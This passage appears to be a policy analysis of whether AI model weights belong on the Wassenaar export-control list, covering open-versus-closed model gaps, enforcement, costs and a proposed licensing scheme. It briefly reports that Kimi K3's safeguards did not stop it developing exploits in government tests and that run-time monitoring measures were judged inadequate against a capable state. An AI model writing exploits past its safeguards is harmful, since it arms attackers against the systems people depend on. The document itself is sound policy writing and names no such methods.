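### Do published models defeat the control?

None of the three list clauses would cover published weights, because Wassenaar's general notes exempt anything in the public domain. This exemption matters more now than when the United States wrote its entry, because open models are much stronger. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index Raschka used, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In hacking, AISI measured a gap between open and closed models of six to ten months through most of 2025, which then narrowed to four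 to seven months.

Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. Kimi K3's safeguards also did nothing to stop it from developing exploits in the government tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker who can download such a model gains less from stealing a closed one than BIS assumed in January 2025.

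If the present gaps persist, a buyer who cannot get a leading closed model will still have to wait about three months for an open model of similar general ability, or four to seven months for one with similar hacking skills. That delay could be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws, but it would hardly matter to a government with a ten-year weapons programme.

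A fixed threshold adopted through Wassenaar could not secure even that delay. Open models are three to seven months behind, so anyone could download an equivalent more than a year before the entry took effect in the EU. The threshold would have to rise with the best open model, like the American one, so each model would stay on the list for only a few months.

The entry would also delay fewer people than these figures suggest, because developers of closed models already share their weights with almost no one. A licence requirement would affect only recipients a developer had decided to send the weights to, such as a foreign subsidiary or a joint venture. Most users access closed models through an API, which the compute and capability clauses would not restrict.

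Competitors can use the same API for distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does well generally but poorly on exploits. If so, limiting large-scale copying of answers might protect a developer's lead better than controlling weights. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports a forecast that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, but the recent British figures suggest the opposite.

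Governments could also write an entry that overrides the public-domain exemption. It would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successor without a licence, but it would not bind Moonshot, because China is outside Wassenaar. Users who wanted open weights would have even more reason to choose Chinese ones. Williams (2026) already warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open alternatives.

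Chinese companies may eventually stop publishing the weights of their best models. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers within three days. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, which helps Moonshot compete. A company with plenty of chips would have less reason to publish its weights. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs, a control on Western weights would delay foreign buyers for longer.

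### Transfers that nobody sees

Since customs officers cannot see a file leave over a network, enforcement of any of the four clauses would have to begin inside the company. A licensing authority could require developers to register every copy of a listed model, including where it is stored and who can open it. Auditors could then compare the register with network logs. Registration and audits are realistic for a few frontier developers, but not for every university and start-up that trains a face-recognition network.

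Identifying a stray copy is harder, because a file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. Fine-tuning alters the weights, and so does quantisation, which rounds them to save memory. Under BIS's 2025 rule, foreign-made models stayed covered after either treatment, but an investigator would still have to show that the altered file came from the original.

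Experience with chips suggests that many weights would still get past export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Chips are physical goods that appear in trade statistics, but no similar data exist for weights. Once a capable state has a copy, nobody outside that state can supervise its use. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting models at run time and found none adequate against such a state, although companies already use the technology behind 15 of them.

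A licence requirement would therefore mainly constrain companies that intend to obey it. It would still be useful because the authority can attach conditions on storage and staff access before a company exports the weights, which makes theft harder.

### What it would cost allies and researchers

The compute clause would affect few companies, but constantly, because leading developers release new versions every few months and work with staff and data centres in many countries. A French developer might need a licence to send each version to a South Korean partner. Either general licences for allies or an exemption for vetted employees would remove most of that burden.

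Research would suffer most where scientists need access to the weights, such as when studying how a model works inside or testing it without safeguards. Those who work with published models would be mostly unaffected unless they fine-tuned one and wanted to share the result privately. BIS dealt with this by allowing a certain amount of extra training before a modified open model came under control. A capability clause has no obvious equivalent, because a small amount of fine-tuning can sometimes take a model over the limit.

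The specialised-model clause would put a licence requirement on smaller firms and university laboratories that have never dealt with one. The end-use clause would apply more widely, because anyone who sells a model abroad would have to ask who the customer is. Most sales would require only that check.

### The strongest arguments for and against

BIS made the fullest case for listing weights, arguing that rivals would struggle to recreate them and that a single leak could be permanent. That is a good reason to examine a transfer before it happens, whereas an end-use control usually applies only once someone has grounds for suspicion. Brockmann argues more narrowly that entries for specific technologies, with clear parameters, would help exporters who cannot tell whether the present rules apply to them.

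The strongest case against such an entry comes from researchers who write about computing power in general, not export lists, and whose work Ansari summarises. Hooker argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, so any threshold will soon be at the wrong level. Alexander adds that capable open models have made control through a few chokepoints partly obsolete, because people can run them without a large cloud provider. Gomes concludes that restricting open models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. These objections are more serious for a consensus list than for a national rule, because members take so long to correct a consensus list.

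BIS was right that a leak is permanent, but its claim that rivals could not get comparable weights is much less true now. This strengthens the case against a fixed common entry for general-purpose models. The case is weaker for specialised models, because a sonar network trained on a navy's private recordings may have no published equivalent.

Governments that still want to control general-purpose weights could combine the compute and capability clauses. A developer would have to notify its authority before exporting the weights of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. This would have covered GPT-5 but not DeepSeek-V3. A government institute would then test the model, and the developer would need a licence only if the model was clearly ahead of every published one in a dangerous ability such as writing exploits. The licence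 requirement would lapse after six months unless the institute found that the model was still clearly ahead, and close allies would receive the weights under a general licence.

Wassenaar could not run this system, since it cannot revise an entry twice a year. A few governments with frontier developers could run it under their own laws if they agreed to accept one another's test results. The United States could start with the temporary list category that Mayer Brown suggested after the June 2026 order. Its allies would first have to decide whether a lead of a few months is worth the trouble of licensing.
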